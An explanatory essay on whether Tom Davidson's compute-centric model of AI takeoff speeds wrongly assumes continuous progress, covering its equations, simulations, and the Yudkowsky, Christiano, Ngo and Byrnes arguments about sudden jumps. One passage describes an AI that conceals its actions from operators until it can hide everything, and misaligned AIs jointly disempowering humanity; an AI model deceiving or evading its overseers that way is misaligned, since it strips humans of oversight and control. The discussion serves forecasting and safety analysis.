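# Does Davidson's compute-centric takeoff framework wrongly assume continuity?

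## How does Davidson's model estimate the speed of takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, which models how long takeoff might last. In the model, AI capability rises smoothly with computing power and better algorithms. Critics who share the outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, object that this leaves out the possibility that one insight into how intelligence works could suddenly make AI far more capable.

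Davidson measures takeoff speed as the time from "20%-AI", meaning AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to 100%-AI. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could rearrange their work to do so within a year if they made it a priority. The measure therefore tracks what AI could do, and actual adoption might lag by years. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so 20%-AI could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

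Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Davidson's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is slightly less demanding. It covers AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, even if the world could run only one copy. The difference rarely matters in the simulations, because a developer who can afford to train such a system can usually run a great many copies.

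### A threshold in computing power

The model extends "Bio Anchors", a report in which Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and estimated the amount from analogies with biological systems and from trends in machine learning. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. AGI arrives when the largest training run passes the threshold. The threshold itself stays where it is, and better algorithms help by making each operation count for more. Davidson calls the adjusted quantity effective compute:

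effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × software multiplier

The software multiplier is the number of FLOP with 2020 algorithms needed to match one FLOP with today's algorithms. If researchers learn to train the same system with half the computation, the multiplier doubles. The model represents every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in this multiplier.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the work, gives an example in which AGI needs 1e36 FLOP and some weaker system needs 1e30. The gap is a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude (OOMs). Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and the software multiplier at 40%, for a total of 110%. These are continuous growth rates, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.1 each year, which is about three, or a little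 under half an OOM. Takeoff time is the size of the gap divided by the growth rate, in this case ln(1,000,000) / 1.1 = 13.8 / 1.1 = 12.6, or about 13 years.

For takeoff itself, the distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, but the evidence is weak and anything from 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible. Cotra had estimated the speed by extrapolating past trends. On those trends, effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year at first, and a gap of 4 OOMs takes 11 years to cross.

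Davidson wanted the model to calculate the speed of takeoff. In a post introducing the draft report, Davidson names two major changes to Cotra's framework. In Davidson's model, progress in hardware and software depends on how much people spend on research, and AI systems short of AGI do part of that research.

### Research that responds to investment

For the effect of spending, Davidson borrows what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. More research brings more progress, but each improvement costs more effort than the one before. When research input grows at a steady rate, the model reduces to one line:

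g(O) = r × λ × g(I)

Here g means "growth rate of", I is the research input each year, and O is the output, which is FLOP per dollar for hardware research and the software multiplier for software research. The returns, r, are the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The parallelisation factor, λ, is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Davidson's rough guess for λ is two-thirds, which means that doubling the staff raises the useful input only about 1.6-fold.

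For hardware, Davidson divides the growth rate of FLOP per dollar in graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 (28% a year) by the growth rate of cumulative semiconductor research (5.4%), which gives returns, r, of 5.2. He sets λ to 1 in this calculation. A lower λ would imply a higher r, since the historical record determines only the product of the two.

The software estimate is less certain. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed to match a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, fell by 52% a year, while spending on computer-vision research grew by perhaps 20% a year, a ratio of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, following Cotra's argument that researchers make faster progress on a benchmark they can test against repeatedly than on a system nobody has yet built. The halving is a judgement call, and keeping 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and speed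 up takeoff.

Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Spending on software research then grows at 25% a year and the software multiplier at 31%, so the multiplier doubles every 2.2 years. Spending on hardware research grows at 17%, but this speeds up chip progress only gradually, because returns depend on cumulative research spending, which includes decades of past spending. When annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Meanwhile, the largest training run uses a rising share of the world's AI chips, until that share hits a ceiling.

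Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 once the share of chips stops rising. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Davidson describes this as takeoff in a world where people build AI for demonstrations but never put it to work.

### AI that does part of the research

Using AI for AI research starts a feedback loop. Suppose researchers find a better training algorithm. The software multiplier rises, so the largest training run uses more effective compute, even on the same chips. That run produces AI that can do more tasks, including some in AI research. The AI labour adds to human labour, which raises total research input and brings the next software improvement sooner. Better software also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI on each automated task, which raises research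 input further.

Similar loops run through hardware and the wider economy. AI that helps design chips raises FLOP per dollar, though more slowly, because someone still has to manufacture the new chips. Automation also raises world output, and part of the extra output pays for larger training runs.

The model specifies how many tasks AI can perform after a training run of a given size. In the best-guess scenario, a run of 1e32 effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 1e36 produces AI that can perform all of them. Between those points, Davidson interpolates along a continuous curve, on which each additional order of magnitude of effective FLOP adds more tasks than the last.

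It also needs a rule for what automation does to research. The long report begins with a simple one:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over. As f rises from 0 to 1, research input goes from depending only on people to depending only on AI. In growth rates, the formula becomes g(I) = (1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C). Suppose human research effort grows at 25% a year and effective compute at 100%, which are roughly Davidson's figures. With no automation, total research input grows at 25% a year. With a quarter of the tasks automated, it grows at about 44%, of which AI contributes 25 percentage points. With half automated, it grows at 62.5%.

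This version overestimates what AI can contribute because it ignores bottlenecks. A lab with unlimited programming but only a few people to choose the experiments would soon be waiting for those people. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, therefore uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Its parameter ρ controls how much extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

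The value of ρ limits how much automation can raise output. If AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, the people who did them can move to the remaining 1−x, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). If AI labour on the automated tasks then becomes unlimited, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)). When ρ is −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 1.95, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters by between 4 and 64. A more negative ρ lowers the maximum towards the minimum.

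Production also requires inputs other than work done by people or AI. Hardware research needs laboratory equipment, and software research needs chips for experiments. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account on the model's website, gives three CES functions that combine the inputs, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Their output at each time step determines how much capital, compute and automation is available in the next.

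In an appendix to the long report, Davidson reruns several scenarios with AI's contribution switched off. "Aggressive" settings favour a fast takeoff, and "conservative" settings favour a slow one.

| Scenario in the *Takeoff speeds report* | Years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, without AI automation | With AI automation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.5× |
| Medium, best guess | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.8× |
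| Long, best guess | 63.6 | 15.7 | 4.1× |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3× |
| Medium, conservative | 46.5 | 27.0 | 1.7× |

Davidson summarizes the effect of automation as a speed-up of about 2.5 times, though the figures range from 1.7 to 4.5. For the best-guess scenario, Open Philanthropy's shorter summary gives about 12 years without automation, rather than 14.0, and about 5 years with it.

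A toy calculation in a footnote to the summary gives the same 2.5. Let x be the fraction of the way to full automation that remains, falling from 1 to 0. Without help from AI, progress runs at a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. With help, let the speed be 1/x, which rises as x falls. The last 80% then takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, and 0.8 divided by 0.32 is 2.5. Most of the gain comes late, as in the simulations, where AI speeds up research only a little at the start of takeoff and enormously near the end.

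### The headline results

Nobody knows the right values for most of these inputs, so the main results come from sampling them. Epoch AI coded the model and ran it on 10,000 sets of parameter values, as described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the Open Philanthropy summary, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Takeoff finishes within 0.8 years in 10% of runs and takes more than 12.5 years in another 10%. These figures exclude runs in which full automation does not arrive by 2100.

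The median takeoff is shorter than the five years in the best-guess scenario for two reasons. In some runs, the threshold for AGI is low, which leaves no room for a wide gap and lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. In other runs, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so it has already sped up when the measured takeoff period begins.

The version on the model's website has a slightly slower takeoff, with a median of 3.6 years and AGI arriving in 2045, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The summary's median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median, although both use the same distribution for the training threshold.

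That threshold matters more to the speed of takeoff than any other input. Davidson's median estimate is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Lowering the median to about 1e31 shortens the typical takeoff to 1.7 years, partly because if AGI takes less compute to train, its requirement can't be many orders of magnitude above that of 20%-AI. If the threshold stays fixed, though, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, since useful AI appears later and has less time to help with research. Playing with the model, Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years delays 100%-AI by three years.

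Davidson's own forecast keeps the median at 3 years but widens the range, with a 10% chance that takeoff takes less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20. The wider range accounts for factors the simulation omits, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in deploying AI.

Davidson's measure of takeoff ends at 100%-AI, but he expects progress to continue to superintelligence, AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI unless people choose to slow down. He bases this mainly on how much research labour AI could supply. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he supposes that 20,000 researchers now need two years to double the software multiplier, or 40,000 researcher-years, and that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AGI exists, requiring 4 million researcher-years. But a tenth of the compute from a fairly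 modest AGI training run could run some 100 million AI researchers, who would finish within about a month.

The returns to software research determine whether the doublings after that one come faster or slower. With a fixed stock of chips, the doublings speed up if r × λ exceeds 1, because each doubling of cumulative research then more than doubles the AI workforce that carries out the next. On current data, r × λ is well above 1. But Davidson expects returns to fall as easy improvements run out and experiments compete for scarce chips, and he puts the probability of this acceleration at about 65%.

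## Where does the model assume continuity, and can it represent a jump?

People use "continuity" for three different claims about AI progress. The first is that progress has no jumps, so slightly more research or computing power always produces slightly better AI. The second is that progress is slow. The third is that effective compute determines capability, so anyone who knew the size of a training run and the quality of its algorithms could work out which tasks the resulting AI can do. None of these claims implies the others. Progress can be very fast without jumps, and AI could improve in small steps even if some of its abilities came from ideas that no quantity of compute can replace.

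Davidson's model assumes that progress has no jumps and that effective compute determines capability. A sudden, decisive insight would threaten both assumptions. However, the model's results contradict the claim that progress is slow. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that automation may still happen very quickly without discrete jumps, and roughly 15% of the simulated takeoffs last less than a year.

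### Smooth research on a single scale

The model excludes jumps mainly because of how it represents software research. Davidson's best guess is that each doubling of cumulative research yields 1.25 doublings of the software multiplier. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms, or about ten doublings, requires cumulative research to grow to about 250 times its current total. This relationship cannot produce a case in which one team, after perhaps a few months' work, finds a single insight that makes training a thousand times more efficient.

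Running the model 10,000 times with different inputs doesn't add a jump either. Davidson samples the returns to software research from a wide range, 0.8 to 5. At the top of that range, a thousandfold improvement in software requires only a quadrupling of cumulative research, which would be very fast progress. The sampling covers uncertainty about how fast software improves as research accumulates, but in every run the improvement is gradual.

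The single scale of effective compute is a separate assumption. Davidson supposes that some quantity of compute would have been enough to train AGI "with 2020 algorithms", and that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current machine learning, without a new algorithmic paradigm. "With 2020 algorithms" means that the experts of 2020 get two to five years to experiment with the extra compute and design the training run, so they could still find some new tricks.

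This scale expresses every idea as an equivalent increase in FLOP. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which having a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and pick the best improved its performance as much as making it 30 times larger. The conversion makes sense for ideas like that. It works less well when an idea helps some systems more than others, and the *Takeoff speeds report* mentions that some algorithmic advances seem to save more compute on large training runs than on small ones. In that case there is no single software multiplier. And if an algorithm gave AI an ability that 2020 methods could not reach with any amount of compute, its multiplier would have to be infinite.

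A finite jump can still fit on the effective compute scale, as an overnight rise of several orders of magnitude in the software multiplier. The model's other equations could then continue from the new value. So the model excludes jumps because its research function is smooth, not because it assumes that effective compute determines capability.

### A task curve drawn from one number

The curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can perform depends on only two user inputs, the compute needed for AGI and the effective FLOP gap. The code places each threshold a fixed number of gaps below AGI, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The threshold for half of all tasks is four-sevenths of a gap below AGI, the threshold for 10% is about 1.2 gaps below, and the threshold for the first tasks is 1.5 gaps below. If AGI needs 1e36 FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, AI can perform half of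 all tasks at about 5e33 FLOP, 10% at about 1.4e31 and the first tasks at 1e30.

The gap is meant to measure the distance between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, but in the model it also determines how hard the easy tasks are. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thinks, but keeps 20%-AI at 1e32. The gap widens to 7 OOMs, which stretches the curve in both directions and lowers the threshold for 5% of tasks about twelvefold. Investors in the model then wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years earlier, although the person has learned nothing about easy tasks.

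A critic who worked through the code objected that this hidden choice determines much of the output, and tested a case close to the secret sauce. In that case, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, as in the best guess, and then a trick like chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) lets it do all the rest. To enter this, the user sets the AGI threshold to 1e32 and the gap to almost nothing. Takeoff shrinks to just over nine months. But these settings also move the thresholds for easy tasks to just below 1e32, so the wake-up comes three years later than in the best guess, and AGI arrives only a little more than a year earlier. When the critic rewrote the curve so that the thresholds below 20% stayed in place, the wake-up did not move and AGI arrived 3.4 years earlier.

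The replacement curve is arbitrary too. If tasks bunch above 20%, they may well bunch below it. The criticism also undermines the model's dates more than its takeoff speeds. In the case of the trick, takeoff lasts about as long on either curve. With harder final tasks, it lasts 8.6 years on Davidson's curve and 11 on the critic's. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about the gap.

### How wide is the gap?

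There is little evidence for the size of the gap, which matters because so much depends on it. The *Takeoff speeds report* draws on several kinds of evidence, and they disagree.

Differences between domains suggest about 5 OOMs. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT language models and found that the first benchmark would pass 90% with 4 or 5 OOMs less training compute than the last. Davidson lowers this to 3 because training methods have become more efficient, then adds a guess of 2 because paid work is more varied than a set of language benchmarks. Training compute varies by a similar amount between types of system. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had about as many parameters as the first GPT model but took some 4 OOMs more compute to train.

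Brain comparisons suggest a narrower gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10% increases, so a very speculative extrapolation gives 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute rises with the square of a model's size, a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute, or 2 OOMs. Other assumptions bring this down to half an OOM, and Davidson settles on 2 to 3 OOMs. Comparisons between species give estimates from 1 OOM, for chimpanzees and humans, to 6, for rats and humans, with a best guess of 3.

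All the brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single quantity, but machines' strengths and weaknesses differ from humans'. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do. If AI automates a fifth of tasks by exploiting strengths like this, it may do so long before it can manage the rest. For this reason, Davidson gives more weight to the differences between domains than to the brain comparisons, which brings the overall estimate to 4 OOMs.

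At the narrow end of Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs, the model's output looks almost like a jump. With a gap of 1 OOM, the whole task curve covers 1.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 32. Davidson estimates that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Another step of that size could take developers from AI that can readily perform almost none of the economy's tasks to AI that can perform all of them, with no intermediate system to study. One company could do it by buying most of a chipmaker's output for a year, a scenario the *Takeoff speeds report* considers. The curve is still continuous, so a developer who had 20%-AI and stopped after tripling the compute would have a system that could do about half of all tasks.

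### What Davidson adds by hand

Davidson lists the assumption of continuous improvement among the framework's limitations. If progress is jumpy, takeoff could be fast even across a wide gap, so leaving jumps out biases the simulation towards slower takeoffs. Davidson uses his judgement to raise the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, mostly to allow for a jump. He also lengthens takeoff in general by about 30% to account for delays in deploying AI, moving people to other work and gathering data.

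The table compares the simulation's results with Davidson's personal probabilities. Each figure is a number of years, and takeoff has the given probability of finishing within that time. In the research columns, the years start when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware research, rather than in the whole economy.

| Probability that takeoff is over | Whole economy, simulation | Whole economy, Davidson | AI research, simulation | AI research, Davidson |
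|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | not given | 0.1 | not given | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The two corrections nearly cancel at the median, but at the fast end they make takeoff less than half as long as in the simulation. Anyone who quotes the simulated figures as Davidson's forecast therefore leaves out the possibility that worries the critics. Davidson calls the adjustment "eye-balled" and the probabilities "massively in flux", so the adjusted figures don't have the authority of the 10,000 runs.

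### A new paradigm is not a narrow gap

A user who believes in a secret sauce can enter a very narrow gap, but this does not capture every type of jump, as Davidson acknowledges and critics have explained. A narrow gap means that capability rises steeply just before AGI, at whatever level of compute AGI requires. A new paradigm could reduce the compute required. It could also arrive before training runs reach any particular size, since a sufficiently clever person might think of it today.

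In a toy case, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, with no feedback from AI to research. AGI is 8 OOMs away and the gap is 4 OOMs, so 20%-AI arrives in year 4 and AGI in year 8. We can then compare the effect of narrowing the gap with that of a jump in the software multiplier.

| Toy case | 20%-AI arrives | AGI arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-OOM gap, no jump | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
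| 1-OOM gap, no jump | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| 4-OOM gap, 3-OOM jump in year 5 | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| 4-OOM gap, 3-OOM jump in year 1 | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 years |
| 4-OOM gap, 5-OOM jump in year 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 | None |

Narrowing the gap to 1 OOM and adding a 3-OOM jump in year 5 both give a one-year takeoff, but the jump brings AGI three years sooner. The two cases would also feel different to people living through them. With the narrow gap, AI remains below 20% until year 7 and then improves very quickly but steadily. With the jump, people have a year of useful AI and ordinary progress and would reasonably expect AGI to be three years off, but it arrives right after that year.

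The same jump in year 1 leaves the length of takeoff unchanged, because the whole jump happens before AI reaches 20%. Only the part of a jump that falls inside the gap shortens takeoff. A 5-OOM jump in year 3 begins below the gap and ends at AGI, so AI passes 20% and 100% at the same moment and takeoff has zero length.

Feedback would widen the contrast. In Davidson's full model, narrowing the gap while keeping the threshold fixed delays AGI, whereas a jump brings it forward. Using a narrow gap to represent a possible breakthrough therefore makes the forecast date later when it should be earlier.

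A user can get the dates right by changing both inputs. In the toy case, placing AGI 5 OOMs away and setting the gap to 1 OOM gives 20%-AI in year 4 and AGI in year 5, the same dates as the jump in year 5. But the user has to know in advance when the breakthrough will come. The inputs also no longer fit Davidson's definitions, because the AGI threshold is the compute required with 2020 algorithms, and in this case those algorithms still needed 8 OOMs. The model can reproduce a jump that the user has already specified, but it doesn't help the user judge how likely one is.

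Davidson counts a discontinuity as substantial if it delivers more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and gives one near the human level a probability of about 6%. The largest jump in the toy case's table is worth five years, too few to count as substantial, but it eliminates takeoff altogether. The 6% is therefore not an estimate of how likely a jump is to make takeoff sudden, because much smaller jumps could do that if they came at the wrong time.

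## Could one insight make AI suddenly far more capable?

People who expect a jump in AI capabilities usually expect it to come from a "secret sauce", a single insight into how intelligence works that would suddenly make AI far more capable. The premises and conclusion of the argument are as follows.

1. General ability, the kind that carries over from one field to another, depends on a few key insights.
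2. Before researchers find those insights, more computing power buys little general ability.
3. Once they find them, they can quickly build a much more capable system.
4. Therefore, the trend before the insights does not predict what happens after them.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If computing power can produce general ability without the insights, AI may have transformed the economy before anyone finds them. If an insight takes ten years to engineer into a working system, progress will look gradual even though one idea caused it. Davidson rejects the second premise, because he assumes in his model that some quantity of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020.

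### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky defended the argument in 2021 against Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI's usefulness to grow continuously. Their debate, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), concerns Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and begins with Yudkowsky's comments on it. Davidson thanks Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for feedback on the compute-centric report, but the debate took place two years before the report came out.

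Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world.

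Yudkowsky accepts that the slightly worse AI will exist but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. A system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. People can always find precursors in hindsight, but those precursors may have done nothing that anyone outside the field noticed.

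One of Yudkowsky's comparisons is with a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the design makes an enormous difference to the output. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 cuts the neutrons to less than a ten-thousandth of their starting number, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies them by about 22,000.

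This is a weak objection to Davidson, though it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that smooth causes must have smooth effects. The explosion comes from feedback, which Davidson's model already includes. In the model, software progress accelerates if r × λ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but capability rises without a break in both cases. A secret sauce would have to be something more than feedback, such as a sudden rise in the multiplication factor.

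Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns an AI's behaviour rather than its abilities. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has reason to wait, since they would catch it, but once it can hide everything, it has reason to act. A small improvement in its ability to hide could thus change its behaviour completely. The *Takeoff speeds report* allows for such cases by separating takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impact. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a blog post about the report, Davidson expects impact to rise very suddenly if misaligned AIs realise together that they can disempower humanity. The world could therefore suffer an abrupt shock even if capabilities grew smoothly.

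Christiano also expects rapid change. In his scenario, AI at some point makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the six-month doubling and all later ones would fit into a year. He claims that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and he sees no reason why such AI should first appear with a doubling time of ten seconds.

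Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a radically better demo that was still not useful, and predicted a succession of slightly less bad coding assistants that would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. His prediction has held up well. Five years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and it reached that level over many successive models. Yudkowsky had predicted "various jumps" in Codex's capability over the years, which is too vague to score.

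### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky repeatedly cites the step from chimpanzee to human. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, but the difference in ability is far more than threefold, since humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees are nowhere near doing so. Natural selection did not have time to add very many genes. It selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a brain can open up a huge number of fields at once, and that similar changes to AI designs are probably possible.

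The threefold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans might explain the step without any secret sauce. Davidson points out that, under the usual rule for training language models, a model three times larger also gets three times as much data, so training it takes roughly ten times the compute. If chimpanzees could not perform 20% of human tasks even had evolution optimised them for it, a tenfold increase in compute might be enough to go from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. Capability would then rise very steeply but continuously. The chimpanzee example supports a jump only if the extra brain size does not account for most of the difference.

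Christiano replies differently, arguing that chimpanzees are nearly useless at science and engineering because evolution did not select for those abilities. Traits that are not selected for can change abruptly, but AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. If general ability is as valuable as Yudkowsky thinks, they will pursue it early, even if it makes their systems slower or more expensive, and will have weak general systems long before strong ones.

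Yudkowsky concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different if people select for generality, and he finds it very plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than the first humans were. But he calls the rest of the case an argument from ignorance, because a reason why AI might differ from evolution doesn't show that the difference will produce a smooth curve. He also thinks a weak general system would not stay weak for long, because its developers could give it 100 times more compute and it might already have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code.

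In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo identifies two claims that Christiano's reply depends on, and thinks both need testing. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, so evolution could have produced culture gradually if it had been selecting for it. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

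Ngo grants that chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills, but they seriously lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a proto-language, including parrots, which have no physical difficulty forming words. This counts against Christiano's reply, because if a little language were easy to evolve and useful in small amounts, we would expect some other species to have it. A little language may be worth almost nothing to a parrot, in which case the reply could still hold. But language may only work once several abilities are in place together, and then selecting for it would not have made it arrive gradually.

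The claim about researchers seems less suspect, though it can fail. Developers optimise for the benchmarks and products they have, so they may dismiss a useful change because it hurts performance at first. Evolution missed simple changes because it was selecting for something else, and researchers can miss them for the same reason. Still, thousands of people are looking for changes to AI that bring large rewards, and unlike evolution, they can try an idea because they expect it to help later. Ngo himself thinks these doubts justify only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

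Davidson considers a version of the chimpanzee argument that avoids Christiano's reply. If evolution had been selecting for speed, animals would have become faster gradually, until one species became clever enough to build cars and broke the trend. So the quantity we are measuring can jump even when a process selects for exactly that quantity, because a new and much better way of producing it may appear.

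Davidson shifts his view only a little in response. The argument rests on a single hypothetical case. He also judges that such a case would be only two or three times as likely in a world where AI progress jumps as in one where it doesn't, which would raise a 5% probability of a jump to between 10% and 14%. Finally, AI labs, unlike evolving species, constantly read about and copy each other's inventions, which gives early, clumsy versions of an idea a chance to spread.

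### How often do technologies jump?

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a substantial discontinuity at 6%, and says he finds the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing. He counts a jump as substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, which is a high bar. He expects human investment alone to produce an average of half an order of magnitude (OOM) of progress a year. At that pace, ten years of progress would be 5 OOMs, more than his best guess for the entire distance from 20%-AI to AGI.

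The research group AI Impacts used the same yardstick in its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation*, a survey of past technologies. For each candidate for sudden progress, it extended the earlier trend in performance and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the advance represented. Ten events clearly represented more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and another 53 were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic case, with thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram.

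These counts show that large jumps happen, but they are hard to turn into a probability for AI. AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its cases are not a fair sample of technologies. The cases also have different causes. Nuclear weapons depended on new physics, which fits the secret-sauce argument well. The Pyramid of Djoser and the steamship *Great Eastern*, also on the list, broke records mainly because somebody decided to build something enormous. The AI equivalent would be a company suddenly spending far more on a training run, which needs no new insight.

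Christiano expects fewer jumps in AI as the field grows, because sudden progress is easier on problems that have received little money. Computer Go was such a problem until DeepMind put a large team on it, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates how far the result departed from the trend once the extra spending is taken into account. By the time AGI is near, Christiano expects a newcomer to face an industry that has invested trillions of dollars in research, which lowers the probability that a simple and profitable idea remains unused. This argument is much weaker if the missing idea is hard to find for reasons that money cannot fix, as the most detailed recent version of the secret-sauce argument holds.

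### Byrnes and the brain's algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that today's large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent, and that a different kind of AI will do so abruptly, a scenario known as "foom". Byrnes expects this AI to work on the same principles as the brain, and offers the cortex as proof that a powerful undiscovered learning algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and is simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes argues that if any current theory of it were correct and complete, someone could use that theory to write a program that did what people do.

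Byrnes guesses that training human-level AI from scratch will take about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4's training run took about 2e25 FLOP, so the new algorithm would need about 2e22. Davidson's median for AGI is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. To close that gap, the software multiplier would have to reach about 50 trillion, a gain of nearly 14 OOMs. At Davidson's best-guess returns to software research, this would require cumulative research to grow about 90 billion-fold, so the model in effect rules out what Byrnes expects.

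Byrnes also thinks that once the new AI starts to look relevant, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. A single training run might pass both points. For comparison, Davidson supposed in his illustration of progress after AGI that one doubling of the software multiplier would take 4 million researcher-years.

The short distance has to do with imitation. LLMs become useful early because they learn from human text, which contains a great deal of knowledge that people have already worked out. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system would remain unimpressive for a long time, especially next to LLMs. But anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it from reaching human level.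 People who expect a smooth takeoff therefore need to name a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes cannot think of one.

None of this depends on AI improving itself. Byrnes uses a formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

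The speed of AI progress depends on the ratio of optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving AI, to recalcitrance, which is how hard AI is to improve. In Davidson's model, takeoff is fast because AI adds so much research effort that optimisation power outgrows recalcitrance. In Byrnes's view, recalcitrance collapses when researchers change paradigm, so takeoff is fast even if the effort stays the same. This jump happens before AI is good enough to do excellent AI research.

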